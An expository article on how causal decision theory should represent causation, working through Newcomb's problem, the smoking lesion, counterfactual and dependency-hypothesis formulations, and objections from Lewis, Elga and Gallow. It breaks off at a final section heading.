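# How Causal Decision Theory Should Represent Causation: Counterfactuals, Interventions and Causal Graphs

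## What causal decision theory asks of an account of causation

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice that values an act by what it would bring about, not by what it merely indicates. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), values an act by how probable good and bad outcomes are given that the agent does it. The two theories agree in most decisions. They make different recommendations when an act is a symptom of something the agent cares about but cannot influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT is the prevailing view among theorists who draw the distinction.

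To follow CDT, an agent needs opinions about what would happen if she took each of her options, although she will take only one. Since the late 1960s, philosophers and statisticians have offered several formal accounts of such judgements, none of which is generally accepted.

### Credence and expected utility

A *credence* is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. *Utility* measures how much the agent values an outcome. A *partition* of states is a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, such as "the student passes the exam" and "the student does not pass". The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities in each state of the partition, weighted by the probabilities of those states.

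Suppose a student decides not to study because studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. Her argument fails because it ignores the effect of studying on the probability of passing. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives numbers for this example. Passing is worth 5 without studying and 1 with it; failing is worth −2 without studying and −8 with it. Not studying therefore *dominates* studying, meaning it gives a better result in every state. But the student's credence in passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not, so studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

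The general formula lets the weights vary with the act:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ if A) × U(A & Sᵢ)

The sum runs over the states S₁, S₂ and so on. "P(Sᵢ if A)" is a placeholder for the probability of a state if the agent does A, and the two theories define it differently. One standard candidate is conditional probability, P(S | A) = P(S & A) / P(A), which is defined whenever P(A) is above zero. It is the share of A's probability that falls on cases where S also holds. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) uses conditional probability here, which gives EDT.

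### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case that poses a problem for this reading, and Nozick (1969) published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing.

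| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility be proportional to money. Let the predictor correctly predict the choices of 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. Let the agent's credence that the predictor forecast one-boxing be 0.5 before she conditions on either act.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that assuming the same accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers is only a simplification. The problem depends on how accurate the predictor is about each group separately, so high overall accuracy is not enough. If 99% of people two-boxed, a predictor who always forecast two-boxing would be right 99% of the time with no skill, and the rare one-boxer would find nothing in the box. Neal also requires that the predictor fill the boxes before the agent begins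 her final deliberation, that nothing change their contents afterwards, and that she care only about her winnings from this one episode.

EDT uses probabilities conditional on the act:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

CDT holds the prediction fixed, because the agent can no longer do anything about it:

- One-boxing: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000
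- Two-boxing: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

CDT favours two-boxing for any credence p that the million is there, not only 0.5, because one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000 more. With these prizes, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. This is why Neal can argue that a predictor using present-day methods and ordinary statistical patterns could set up a genuine Newcomb problem.

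One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, and nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that the people in the second group could never have got a million. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds another argument for taking both. Suppose a friend who wants the agent to do well has looked inside the opaque box. The friend will tell her to take both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full, so she knows what the advice would be without hearing it. The argument is strong, but it assumes that she should follow advice that holds the contents fixed, which a convinced one-boxer will not accept.

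### The smoking case

A medical example has the same structure but no predictor. According to the same chapter, tobacco companies in the 1950s responded to the link between smoking and cancer by suggesting that a genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and the disease. The example supposes that they were right. Philosophers usually call the disposition a lesion and the example "the smoking lesion".

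Smoking is worth +10 to the agent and cancer −100, and the two values add. Of smokers, 20% get cancer, compared with 2% of everyone else. Half the population smokes, so the overall cancer rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%. The lesion accounts for the whole difference in cancer rates between smokers and others, and smoking does no harm.

Under EDT, the expected value of smoking is 10 − 0.20 × 100 = −10 and that of abstaining is −0.02 × 100 = −2, so the agent should abstain. Her choice does not affect whether she has the lesion, so CDT uses the same 11% risk for both acts. Smoking is then worth 10 − 11 = −1 and abstaining −11, so she should smoke.

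Far fewer people object to CDT in the lesion case than in Newcomb's problem. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses the lesion case as a running example because it is relatively uncontroversial. Yudkowsky, in *Causal decision theories*, criticizes CDT but attributes its wide adoption to agreement about a similar case, in which a parasite makes people enjoy petting cats.

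Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence". If the lesion causes smoking by producing a craving, an agent who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking gives her no more. Her conditional probability of cancer is then the same whether she smokes or not, so EDT permits her to smoke. Ellery Eells extended the idea to Newcomb's problem: the agent's beliefs and desires cause both her choice and the prediction, so once she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. The usual objection is that people may not know their own motives this well, or may not know how those motives lead to a choice, and a theory of rational choice should apply to them too. The figures above assume an agent of that kind, who arrives at 20% and 2% after taking account of everything she can tell about herself.

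### One formula, two ways of supposing

| Act | Expected utility under EDT | Expected utility under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Two-box | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Smoke | −10 | −1 |
| Abstain | −2 | −11 |

Both columns use the same formula and the same utilities, and differ only in the value of "the probability of the outcome if the act is done". EDT uses 0.99 for the probability that the box is full if the agent one-boxes, and CDT uses 0.5. EDT uses 0.20 for the probability of cancer if she smokes, and CDT uses 0.11.

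English has two phrasings for the two probabilities. Yudkowsky illustrates them with a familiar pair of sentences about President Kennedy's assassination. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true because Kennedy was shot, so if we learned that Oswald was innocent, we would look for another gunman. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is false unless a second gunman was standing by. To assess it, we keep the world as it was up to the decision to shoot, change the decision, and work out what follows. This second kind of sentence is a *counterfactual*, "if A were the case, B would be the case", written A > B. EDT supposes an act in the first way and CDT in the second.

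The word "causal" in the theory's name also calls for caution, because CDT needs an account of influence, of which things vary with the agent's choice, rather than a verdict on which event caused which. The slogan that one should choose the act with the best effects is therefore slightly off, as Gallow shows in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* with an example from Brian Hedden. You want a window broken, and someone else's rock is about to break it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window instead, so your throw will cause the breaking. But the window will break whether or not you throw, so the breaking gives you no reason to spend the energy.

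### What a formal account must supply

A formal account of influence needs a representation of causal structure, a rule for supposing that an act is performed, and a way to average over what the agent does not know.

Statistics alone cannot determine the causal structure. In a variant of the smoking case with the same statistics, there is no lesion and smoking itself causes the extra cancers. Half the population still smokes, and the cancer rates are still 20% among smokers and 2% among non-smokers. But smoking now raises the agent's risk from 2% to 20%, so CDT assigns the same values as EDT, −10 to smoking and −2 to abstaining. Two agents who agree on all the frequencies and share the same tastes should therefore act differently if only one believes in the lesion, and the formalism must represent that belief.

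Even an agent who knows the whole structure needs a rule for supposing an act she may not perform. Gallow imagines someone who has just two-boxed against a perfect predictor and received $1,000. If she had one-boxed, one can say, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would be a millionaire. One can also say that the predictor would still have forecast two-boxing, and she would have nothing. Many people can read both claims as true. The first lets the past differ in order to account for the act, which philosophers call *backtracking*. CDT requires the second, which holds fixed everything except the choice and what the choice influences. If CDT allowed backtracking, it too would value one-boxing at 990,000 with a 99% predictor. Yudkowsky complains that academic discussions often take the right counterfactual probabilities as given. That is true of much of the writing on puzzle cases,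 but it overlooks the philosophers who have tried to explain where those probabilities come from.

The agent must average over states because she does not know what the predictor forecast or whether she has the lesion, and a careless choice of states can undo the causal reasoning unnoticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy redraws Newcomb's problem with the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". The agent's credence that the prediction is right is 0.99. If she uses that figure to weight the outcomes of both acts, one-boxing gets 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 and two-boxing gets 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. These are the values EDT gives, even though the calculation uses no conditional probabilities. It goes wrong because her act influences whether the prediction is right. Once the forecast has been made, switching from one box to two turns a correct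 forecast into a mistaken one. A causal theory can restrict the average to states that the act does not influence, or it can keep these states and weight each by its probability under the causal supposition of the act. With the second method, the prediction would be right with probability 0.5 whichever act she chose, and the expected values return to 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing.

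### Agreement on the verdict, disagreement on the formalism

Recent work still treats the question of how CDT should represent causation as open. Sjölander writes that decision theory "still lacks a unified modeling language", that counterfactuals are notoriously hard to interpret, and that decision theorists tend to use causal diagrams as aids to intuition without giving them a definite mathematical status. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* notes that there are many proposals for spelling out CDT and that they may not be equivalent. A forum discussion, *What is a decision theory as a mathematical object*, finds a similar difficulty in defining decision theories in general. EDT takes a probability distribution as its input, CDT takes a causal model, and functional decision theory, a newer rival that evaluates the agent's decision procedure instead of her act, takes a logical model.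 No common definition covers everything that people want from the three.

Two-boxers can agree on the verdict and still differ on all this, because any formalism that holds the prediction fixed while varying the act will find two-boxing better by $1,000. Such formalisms differ on other questions, such as whether there is a fact about how a coin would have landed if someone had tossed it. The formula that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, which weights outcomes by the probabilities of counterfactuals, requires such a fact. David Lewis required only a fact about what the chances would have been, and James Joyce doubted that even those facts always exist. Gallow notes that Lewis and Joyce deliberately worded their theories neutrally so that people with different analyses of influence could accept them.

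Not everyone who accepts CDT takes both boxes. Wolfgang Spohn argued that CDT recommends one-boxing when applied to his causal model, which separates the agent's decision from its execution. Neal defends two-boxing with any predictor that could exist today, but makes an exception for one that simulates the agent's thoughts in full. An agent facing that predictor could not tell whether she was the person or the simulation, and if she was the simulation, her choice would determine what went into the box.

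## Probabilities of counterfactuals, from 1968

In 1968 Robert Stalnaker published a theory of when conditional sentences are true, and within a few years he had applied it to decisions. The theory uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. The counterfactual "if A were the case, C would be the case", written A > C, is true if C holds in the nearest A-world, meaning the world most similar to the actual one among those where A is true. It is false if C fails there. If there is no world in which A is true, Stalnaker counts A > C as true.

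If A is true, the nearest A-world is the actual world, so A > C is true exactly when C is. Since Stalnaker assumes a single nearest A-world, in which C either holds or fails, at least one of A > C and A > not-C must be true, a principle called *conditional excluded middle*. Stalnaker did not specify what makes one world nearer than another, but left that to the context in which someone utters the sentence. Most of the problems described below come from this reliance on context.

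### The formula applied to Newcomb's problem

Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972 with a proposal for reconciling expected utility with two-boxing. He kept the usual formula but replaced the conditional probability of each state with the probability of a counterfactual:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) × U(A & Sᵢ)

The letter was not published until 1981, but Gibbard and Harper (1978) developed the idea and made it public in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They start by observing that a person weighing a major decision does well to ask, of each act, what would happen if she performed it. They then distinguish *value* (V), which uses conditional probabilities and measures how welcome the news of the act would be, from *utility* (U), which uses probabilities of counterfactuals and measures how effective the agent expects the act to be in getting what she wants. They argue that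 U is the genuine expected utility.

The figures used throughout for Newcomb's problem determine the agent's credence in each kind of world. Her credence that the opaque box is full is 0.5, and the predictor is 99% accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers, so her credence that she will take one box must also be 0.5. The last two columns show in which worlds the counterfactual "if she took one box, it would be full" is true, depending on what the nearest one-boxing world shares with the world in question.

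| World | Credence | True if the box's contents stay the same? | True if the predictor's success or failure stays the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes, box full | 0.495 | Yes | Yes |
| One-boxes, box empty | 0.005 | No | No |
| Two-boxes, box full | 0.005 | Yes | No |
| Two-boxes, box empty | 0.495 | No | Yes |

Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper hold the contents fixed. The counterfactual is then true in exactly the worlds where the box is full, so its probability is 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5. "If she took both boxes, the opaque one would be full" is true in the same worlds, so it has the same probability. The formula therefore gives 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing.

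The smoking case works the same way. The agent's credences are 0.10 that she smokes and gets cancer, 0.40 that she smokes and does not, 0.01 that she abstains and gets cancer, and 0.49 that she abstains and does not. If smoking makes no difference to whether she gets cancer, "if she smoked, she would get cancer" is true exactly when she gets cancer, so its probability is 0.11. Smoking is worth −1 and abstaining −11.

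### Why the probability of a conditional is not a conditional probability

The new formula would have changed nothing if P(A > S) were always equal to P(S | A). Stalnaker had himself proposed an equation of this kind in 1970, but Lewis refuted it in 1976 in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*. The equation sounds plausible because someone asked how likely the match is to be wet if it rains seems to be estimating the probability of a wet match given rain.

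Suppose there were a conditional, A → C, whose probability equalled the conditional probability P(C | A) in every belief state an agent could reach by learning something. Take any A and C such that the agent gives nonzero credence both to A with C and to A without C.

1. If she learned C, her probability for C given A would become 1. By hypothesis, her credence in A → C would become 1 too. So P(A → C | C) = 1.
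2. If she learned that C is false, her probability for C given A would become 0. So P(A → C | not-C) = 0.
3. Her present credence in A → C is the average of these two figures, weighted by her credences in C and not-C: P(A → C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not-C) = P(C).
4. By hypothesis P(A → C) also equals P(C | A). So P(C | A) = P(C).

The agent would therefore have to regard any A as irrelevant to any C. In Newcomb's problem, 0.99 would have to equal 0.5, and in the smoking case 0.20 would have to equal 0.11. Lewis called this a triviality result because only credences too simple to distinguish three incompatible possibilities avoid it.

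The proof applies to any proposition offered as the meaning of "if", and it does not depend on any view about nearest worlds. Expected utility can therefore be an average weighted by P(S | A) or a different one weighted by P(A > S), and an agent who maximizes one may fail to maximize the other. The theorem does not show which she should maximize, or that the two must differ in any given decision. The student deciding whether to study, for example, can use either if studying is not a symptom of anything else that affects the result.

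### Why the formula must exclude backtracking

The last column of the table assumes that the predictor is right in the nearest one-boxing world if and only if it is right in the original world. This is a backtracking reading because it lets yesterday's prediction vary with today's choice. The counterfactual is now true in the first and last rows, which have a total probability of 0.99. "If she took both, the opaque box would be full" is true only in the rows where the predictor is wrong, which have a total probability of 0.01. With these probabilities, Gibbard and Harper's formula gives the same values as EDT, 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing.

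This agreement is consistent with Lewis's theorem, which shows only that the two probabilities cannot match in every state of belief. If the agent peeked and found the box full, the probability that it is full given one-boxing would rise to 1, but the probability of the backtracking counterfactual would stay at 0.99.

Whether a theory that uses P(A > S) in place of P(S | A) is causal therefore depends on its similarity ordering, and Stalnaker's truth conditions permit both backtracking and non-backtracking orderings. Terry Horgan, who defends one-boxing, argued in 1981 that the backtracking reading is the right one to use in Newcomb's problem. Kevin Dorst argued in 2013 that anyone attracted to Gibbard and Harper's approach must either accept a theory much closer to EDT than it first appears or stop explaining CDT in terms of counterfactuals.

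A two-boxer can reply that she means the counterfactuals that hold fixed whatever her act does not influence. This is clear, but it presupposes the notion of influence. To explain influence in terms of counterfactuals, we have to specify the similarity ordering without mentioning influence.

### Lewis's ranking of similarity

Lewis tried to do this in 1979, in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*. He ranked the respects in which a world may resemble ours, from most to least important:

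1. It should avoid large, widespread and varied violations of our laws of nature.
2. It should match our world exactly, in every particular fact, over as much of space and time as possible.
3. It should avoid even small, local violations of our laws.
4. Approximate similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing.

The 1979 ranking places approximate similarity low, which answers an objection Kit Fine raised in 1975. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true. Yet a world in which Nixon presses the button and a faulty wire stops the signal looks far more like ours than a world with a nuclear war does. On the 1979 ranking, the world with the war is still nearer. The faulty wire requires an extra small violation of law and produces only an approximate match with our world, because pressing the button still leaves a fingerprint on it and a memory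 in Nixon's head.

In Newcomb's problem the ranking supports the two-boxer's reading. Suppose that the agent in fact takes both boxes, as the predictor foresaw, and the opaque box is empty. In one candidate world, a few neurons fire differently just before she chooses, and she takes one box. This is a small violation of law (Lewis calls it a "miracle"), and everything before it matches our world exactly, including the forecast and the empty box. In another candidate world, the neurons fire differently a day earlier, and the predictor detects her new inclination and puts the million in the box. This world also requires only one small miracle, but it stops matching ours exactly a day sooner, so it is further away. If she had taken one box, then, it would have been empty. Likewise, in the smoking case, a smoker with the lesion still has it in the nearest world where she abstains.

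The ranking does not refer to causes or favor the past over the future. Lewis did not want to rule out backward causation by definition. He thought the difference between past and future comes from the fact that, in our world, every event leaves a great many traces.

### Elga's egg

In 2001 Adam Elga argued in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that the asymmetry does not emerge. In his example, a cook called Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it has cooked. The laws are deterministic, so the state of the world at any time fixes its state at every other time, earlier or later. To determine what would have happened if Gretta had not cracked the egg, we need to find the nearest world in which she didn't, and there are three kinds of candidate.

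- In the *lawful world* nothing violates our laws. Because it differs from ours at 8:00, it differs at every other time as well, and matches our world exactly nowhere.
- In the *early-miracle world* a few extra neurons fire in Gretta's brain shortly before 8:00 and she puts the egg back in the refrigerator. All earlier history matches ours.
- In the *late-miracle world* Gretta never cracks the egg, and a violation of law at 8:05 brings everything into line with our world from then on. All later history matches ours.

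Lewis needs the early-miracle world to be the nearest, and he thought it was, because the late miracle would have to be enormous. At 8:05 in our world, there is cooked egg stuck to the pan, Gretta remembers cracking the egg, and perhaps a neighbour has videotaped her. A miracle would have to change many different things at once to produce all of this in a world where no one had cracked an egg.

Elga replies that moving a few molecules is enough. If we run the laws backwards from the actual state of the world at 8:05, the egg returns its heat to the pan and becomes raw, while vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge on it and throw it up into the shell. To make this easier to picture, Elga reverses the velocity of every particle at 8:05, so that the same motions unfold forwards in time. Of the very many microscopic arrangements that look like a cooked egg in a pan, only a tiny proportion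 would lead to the egg leaping back into its shell. They are thinly scattered among arrangements from which the egg would sit and cool, so some small displacement of a few molecules in the pan will move the system from one of the rare arrangements to an ordinary one. The displaced molecules knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads to the air, and the converging waves never form.

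Restoring the original direction of time gives the late-miracle world. It matches ours exactly after 8:05, but before then the egg began long ago as a puddle of rotten slime in the pan, gradually became fresher, and warmed up just in time to look newly cooked. Gretta's memory and the neighbour's tape came about through similarly improbable coordination. Lewis had assumed that if no one cracked the egg, there could be no traces of the cracking until the miracle produced them. In Elga's world, misleading traces exist before the miracle.

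Elga finds the same sensitivity as in the egg case when milk mixes into coffee, glass shatters, water boils or a balloon pops, because in each of these a small disturbance spreads quickly through the whole system. In such cases the late-miracle world, like the early-miracle world, needs only a small violation of law and matches ours over a vast region, so Lewis's ranking does not place it further from ours than the early-miracle world.

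Elga mentions CDT among the theories that rely on the asymmetry Lewis was trying to derive. A late-miracle world in which the agent takes one box would match ours in everything after the miracle, including her bank balance. If such worlds counted as nearest, she would end up with the same money whichever act she chose, and CDT would imply that no decision matters.

*Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences (2011)* defends Lewis against Elga by adding a criterion to the ranking. Such a criterion could, for instance, penalize violations of the second law of thermodynamics, which would exclude a world full of eggs that un-rot. The difference between past and future would then come from thermodynamics, rather than from the size of miracles as Lewis had hoped.

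A decision theorist can also answer Elga's objection more simply, by stipulating that when we suppose an act, we hold fixed whatever the act does not influence. Gallow reports that Brian Skyrms, another early causal decision theorist, understood his counterfactuals this way. The stipulation is circular as an analysis of influence, but an agent who already has opinions about what she influences can still use it to decide. Elga's objection is therefore a bigger problem for Lewis's analysis of counterfactuals than for CDT.

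### The untossed coin

Even with the right similarity ordering, the formula requires a fact about what would happen under each act. In an example from Gallow, a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you accept, you will lose either $99 or $100, so you should refuse. But suppose the coin is chancy and nothing settles how it would land. Then "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" and "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" are both false. If you are certain of this, you give both a probability of zero, and the value of accepting under the formula is 0 × (−99) + 0 × (−100) = 0. Refusing is also worth 0, so the formula permits you to accept.

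Gallow supposes for simplicity that both counterfactuals are false in every world. If instead the actual world is always the nearest to itself, each counterfactual is true in the worlds where you accept and the coin lands the relevant way. The weights then add up to your credence that you will accept. If that credence is 0.1, each weight is 0.05 and the bet has an expected utility of −9.95 instead of the correct −99.50. You would wrongly prefer the bet to a certain loss of $20, and the bet would look better the less likely you thought you were to accept it.

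Stalnaker's conditional excluded middle was supposed to prevent this, since it guarantees that one of the two counterfactuals is true. To defend the principle, Stalnaker had to explain how there could be a single nearest world in which someone tosses the coin, when a world with heads and a world with tails seem equally similar to ours. He answered that it is indeterminate which of them is nearest. The tie can be broken in several acceptable ways, and a sentence is determinately true only if it is true on all of them. "Either it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" passes this test, because one half is true however the tie is broken, although neither half passes by itself. Philosophers call this method *supervaluation*.

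Gallow points out that supervaluation saves the principle but not the formula. The formula needs a probability for each half of the sentence, and the truth of the whole sentence does not supply one. One could calculate the expected utility separately for each way of breaking the ties and see whether the results agree on whether to bet. With the $100 bet they do, since every answer lies between −100 and −99. But suppose the bet costs $1 and pays $3 for heads, for a net gain of $2 or a net loss of $1. An agent who is sure that she will refuse values the bet at 2 if every tie goes to heads and at −1 if every tie goes to tails. The bet is worth taking, with an expected gain of 50 cents, but that figure comes from the coin's chance of landing heads, not from any choice of nearest world.

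Lewis rejected conditional excluded middle. In *Counterfactuals* (1973) he allowed several worlds to tie for nearest and counted A > C as true only if C holds in all of them. Both counterfactuals about the untossed coin are then false. He argued from the word "might". If no one tossed the coin, it seems true that it might have landed heads if someone had. Lewis took this to deny that it *would* have failed to land heads. Given conditional excluded middle, it follows that it would have landed heads, so "might" comes to mean the same as "would". Stalnaker replied that "might" usually expresses the speaker's uncertainty about what would have happened. The debate about English continues, but CDT should not depend on its outcome, because people have to decide about chancy bets whichever of them is right.

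Lewis's version of CDT uses counterfactuals about the chances of outcomes. Even if nothing settles how the coin would have landed, the chance of heads would have been one half if you had taken the bet. Weighting each outcome by its chance gives −99.50 for the $100 bet and +0.50 for the $1 bet. To generalize this, Lewis replaced separate counterfactuals about states with complete hypotheses about how outcomes depend on acts.

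This difficulty doesn't show up in Newcomb's problem, because the contents of the box are already settled when the agent chooses. The smoking case is affected because the figure of 0.11 for "if she smoked, she would get cancer" depended on there always being a fact about who would get cancer. If the disease is partly a matter of luck, there may be no fact about whether someone who abstains would have got cancer if she had smoked, and the weights will add up to less than one. Averaging the chance of cancer over her uncertainty about the lesion restores the 11% for both acts, and so restores the advice to smoke.

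### Whether this is causation

Gibbard and Harper's formula uses counterfactuals but doesn't mention causes. Attempts to define causation in terms of counterfactuals have well-known problems. Suppose an assassin shoots and kills a victim while a backup stands ready to fire if she misses. Her shot caused the death, but the victim would have died without it. One might expect a decision theory built on counterfactuals to go wrong in the same cases.

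Christopher Hitchcock argued in 2013 that a simple counterfactual account of causation is adequate for making decisions, because the failed definitions were aimed at a different relation, which he calls *actual causation* and others call token causation. Baumgartner and Glynn (2013), in *Introduction to Special Issue on 'Actual Causation'*, describe an actual cause as an event that helped to bring about an effect, in contrast to a backup that could have done so but did not. A historian or a court needs to know which event was the cause and which was the backup, but a person making a decision does not. Céspedes (2013), in *Overdetermination in Intuitive Causal Decision Theory*, concludes from cases with more than one sufficient cause that the concept of causation used in CDT is not the most intuitive one.

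In Hedden's example, a window will break whether or not you throw your rock. Suppose a broken window is worth 10 to you and the effort of throwing is worth −1. If you score each act by its effects, throwing gets 10 − 1 = 9, because your rock would break the window, and doing nothing gets 0. If you score each act by what would be the case if you did it, throwing still gets 9, but doing nothing gets 10. You should do nothing. Hedden concludes that the sound theory is "counterfactual decision theory", which he considers distinct from CDT proper and better than it. He prefers Gibbard and Harper's formula for it.

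He has another case in which the act is itself part of what the agent wants. You have an hour before dinner and can go for a walk or sit at home. You would enjoy the walk, and you would like the dessert to be cake rather than jello, but someone has already made the dessert. Going for a walk does not cause you to go for a walk, so a theory that counts only effects seems to leave out the best reason for going. Gallow replies that CDT has always assigned utilities to outcomes, and an outcome includes the act. Suppose the walk with cake is worth 4, the walk with jello 2, staying in with cake 2, and staying in with jello 0, and that cake and jello are equally likely. The counterfactuals about dessert have probability 0.5 whichever act you choose, so the walk is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 and staying in is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

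Gallow also thinks the theory can keep its name, because the "causal" in CDT refers to causal influence, the relation we describe when we say that whether we catch the bus affects when we arrive. Influence determines what is under your control, whereas actual causation bears on what you are responsible for. If you throw the rock, you will owe someone a new window, even though you had no control over whether it would break. Gallow reviews the theories of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms, Howard Sobel and Joyce, and finds that each either uses counterfactuals or can be formulated with them. All of them advise against throwing. These philosophers sometimes wrote as though good effects were the aim, which Gallow attributes to philosophers not yet having carefully separated the two relations.

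Hedden and his opponents recommend the same acts in the window and walk cases, so their argument is mostly about a label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts Hedden's correction to the slogan about good effects and notes Gallow's case for keeping the name. The dispute would be substantive if ordinary English counterfactuals sometimes backtracked, because an agent who used them unmodified could then decide differently from one who held fixed everything outside her influence. Gallow raises this possibility, but Hedden does not rest his argument on it.

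## Dependency hypotheses and imaging, from 1980

Gibbard and Harper's formula requires a fact about what would happen under each act, and there may be no such fact about an untossed coin or a disease that is partly a matter of luck. Brian Skyrms in 1980 and David Lewis in 1981 removed this requirement. Their agent assigns probabilities to full descriptions of the circumstances in which she is acting and works out how good an act A would be in each, instead of assigning a probability to "if I did A, S would happen".

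### Skyrms's K-expectation

Skyrms separates the factors that the agent's act may influence from those it may not. Each Kᵢ fully specifies the factors outside her influence, and each Cⱼ describes some that she may influence. Exactly one K is true, and exactly one C. The value of an act is its *K-expectation*:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | Kᵢ & A) × U(Cⱼ & Kᵢ & A)

The inner sum is the expected utility of A if the uncontrollable factors are as Kᵢ describes them. The outer sum averages these expected utilities, weighting each by the agent's present credence in that Kᵢ. Those credences are not conditional on A, so the act cannot change the weight given to factors outside her influence.

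In the smoking case the relevant K's are having the lesion and not having it. The cancer rates used so far fit a lesion that half the population has, including 95% of smokers and 5% of everyone else, if 21% of people with the lesion get cancer and 1% of people without it do, whether or not they smoke. Among smokers this gives 0.95 × 21% + 0.05 × 1% = 20%, and among the rest 0.05 × 21% + 0.95 × 1% = 2%. The K-expectations are then:

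- Smoking: 0.5 × (10 − 21) + 0.5 × (10 − 1) = −1
- Abstaining: 0.5 × (−21) + 0.5 × (−1) = −11

EDT would give the lesion a weight of 0.95 when evaluating smoking and 0.05 when evaluating abstaining, which yields −10 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. Both theories use the same conditional probabilities of cancer and differ only in the weight they give the lesion. Neither calculation depends on whether a particular abstainer would have got cancer if she had smoked.

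Skyrms avoided counterfactuals because he found them ambiguous. Gallow reports that Skyrms nevertheless proposed a way to read them, on which the probability of "if I did A, C would happen" is the agent's expected chance of C, given A and the factors outside her influence. On that reading, Skyrms was willing to accept Gibbard and Harper's formula too.

### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

Lewis averages over *dependency hypotheses*. A dependency hypothesis states, as specifically as possible, how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present acts and how they do not. In Newcomb's problem she has two to consider. Either one-boxing would bring her $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, or one-boxing would bring her nothing and two-boxing $1,000. Lewis's formula is:

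EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × U(A & Kᵢ)

U(A & Kᵢ) is the average utility of the worlds in which A and Kᵢ are true, weighted by their probabilities conditional on A & Kᵢ. Expanding U(A & Kᵢ) over the factors the agent may influence gives Skyrms's formula. Since she has a credence of 0.5 in each hypothesis, one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. One-boxing would still be excellent news, since the more lucrative hypothesis is 99% probable given that she one-boxes. This news doesn't affect the result because the formula uses her unconditional credence in each hypothesis.

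The formula requires her to give nonzero credence to every combination of an available act A and a hypothesis K she takes seriously, because otherwise U(A & K) is undefined. With the 99% predictor, her credence in one-boxing and finding the box empty is 0.005, which is enough. If she were certain that the predictor was infallible, that credence would be zero. Lewis replied that no rational agent is that certain of anything, and that even a very small probability defines the utility.

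Lewis separately and more tentatively proposed that each of these hypotheses is a set of counterfactuals, one for each act, stating what the chances would be if the agent did it. For someone with the lesion, the true hypothesis is that her chance of cancer would be 21% if she smoked and 21% if she abstained. This proposal brings back counterfactuals, but they now concern chances, and the formula needs a probability only for each complete set.

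### Why the choice of states matters

Lewis's formula gives causal advice only if the K's are dependency hypotheses. If the K's are instead "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", which her act influences, the unconditional weights of 0.99 and 0.01 again give 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. If she uses a single state that is certain to hold, its weight is 1 and the formula reduces to U(A), the average over all worlds where she does A, which is EDT's value for the act.

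EDT does not have this problem because its weights are conditional on the act, so every way of dividing up the states gives the same value. Lewis's unconditional weights are reliable only when the states form what Joyce (2009) calls a "special partition" in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*.

Finding that partition takes more than listing the things you cannot influence. Gallow gives an example from quantum mechanics, assuming that measurement makes a photon's polarization definite. You can send a filter two photons whose polarizations will match or two whose polarizations will differ. The filter passes 90% of horizontally polarized photons and 10% of vertically polarized ones. Each photon has a 50% chance of passing whichever pair you send, so you cannot influence whether the left one passes or whether the right one does. But you can influence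 whether both pass, because the chance of that is 41% for the matching pair and 9% for the other.

Suppose a bet pays $100 if both pass. Sending the matching pair is then worth $41, and sending the other pair is worth $9. If you treated the four combined results as states outside your influence, you would give them the same weights under both acts and wrongly value the acts equally.

### Moving probability between worlds

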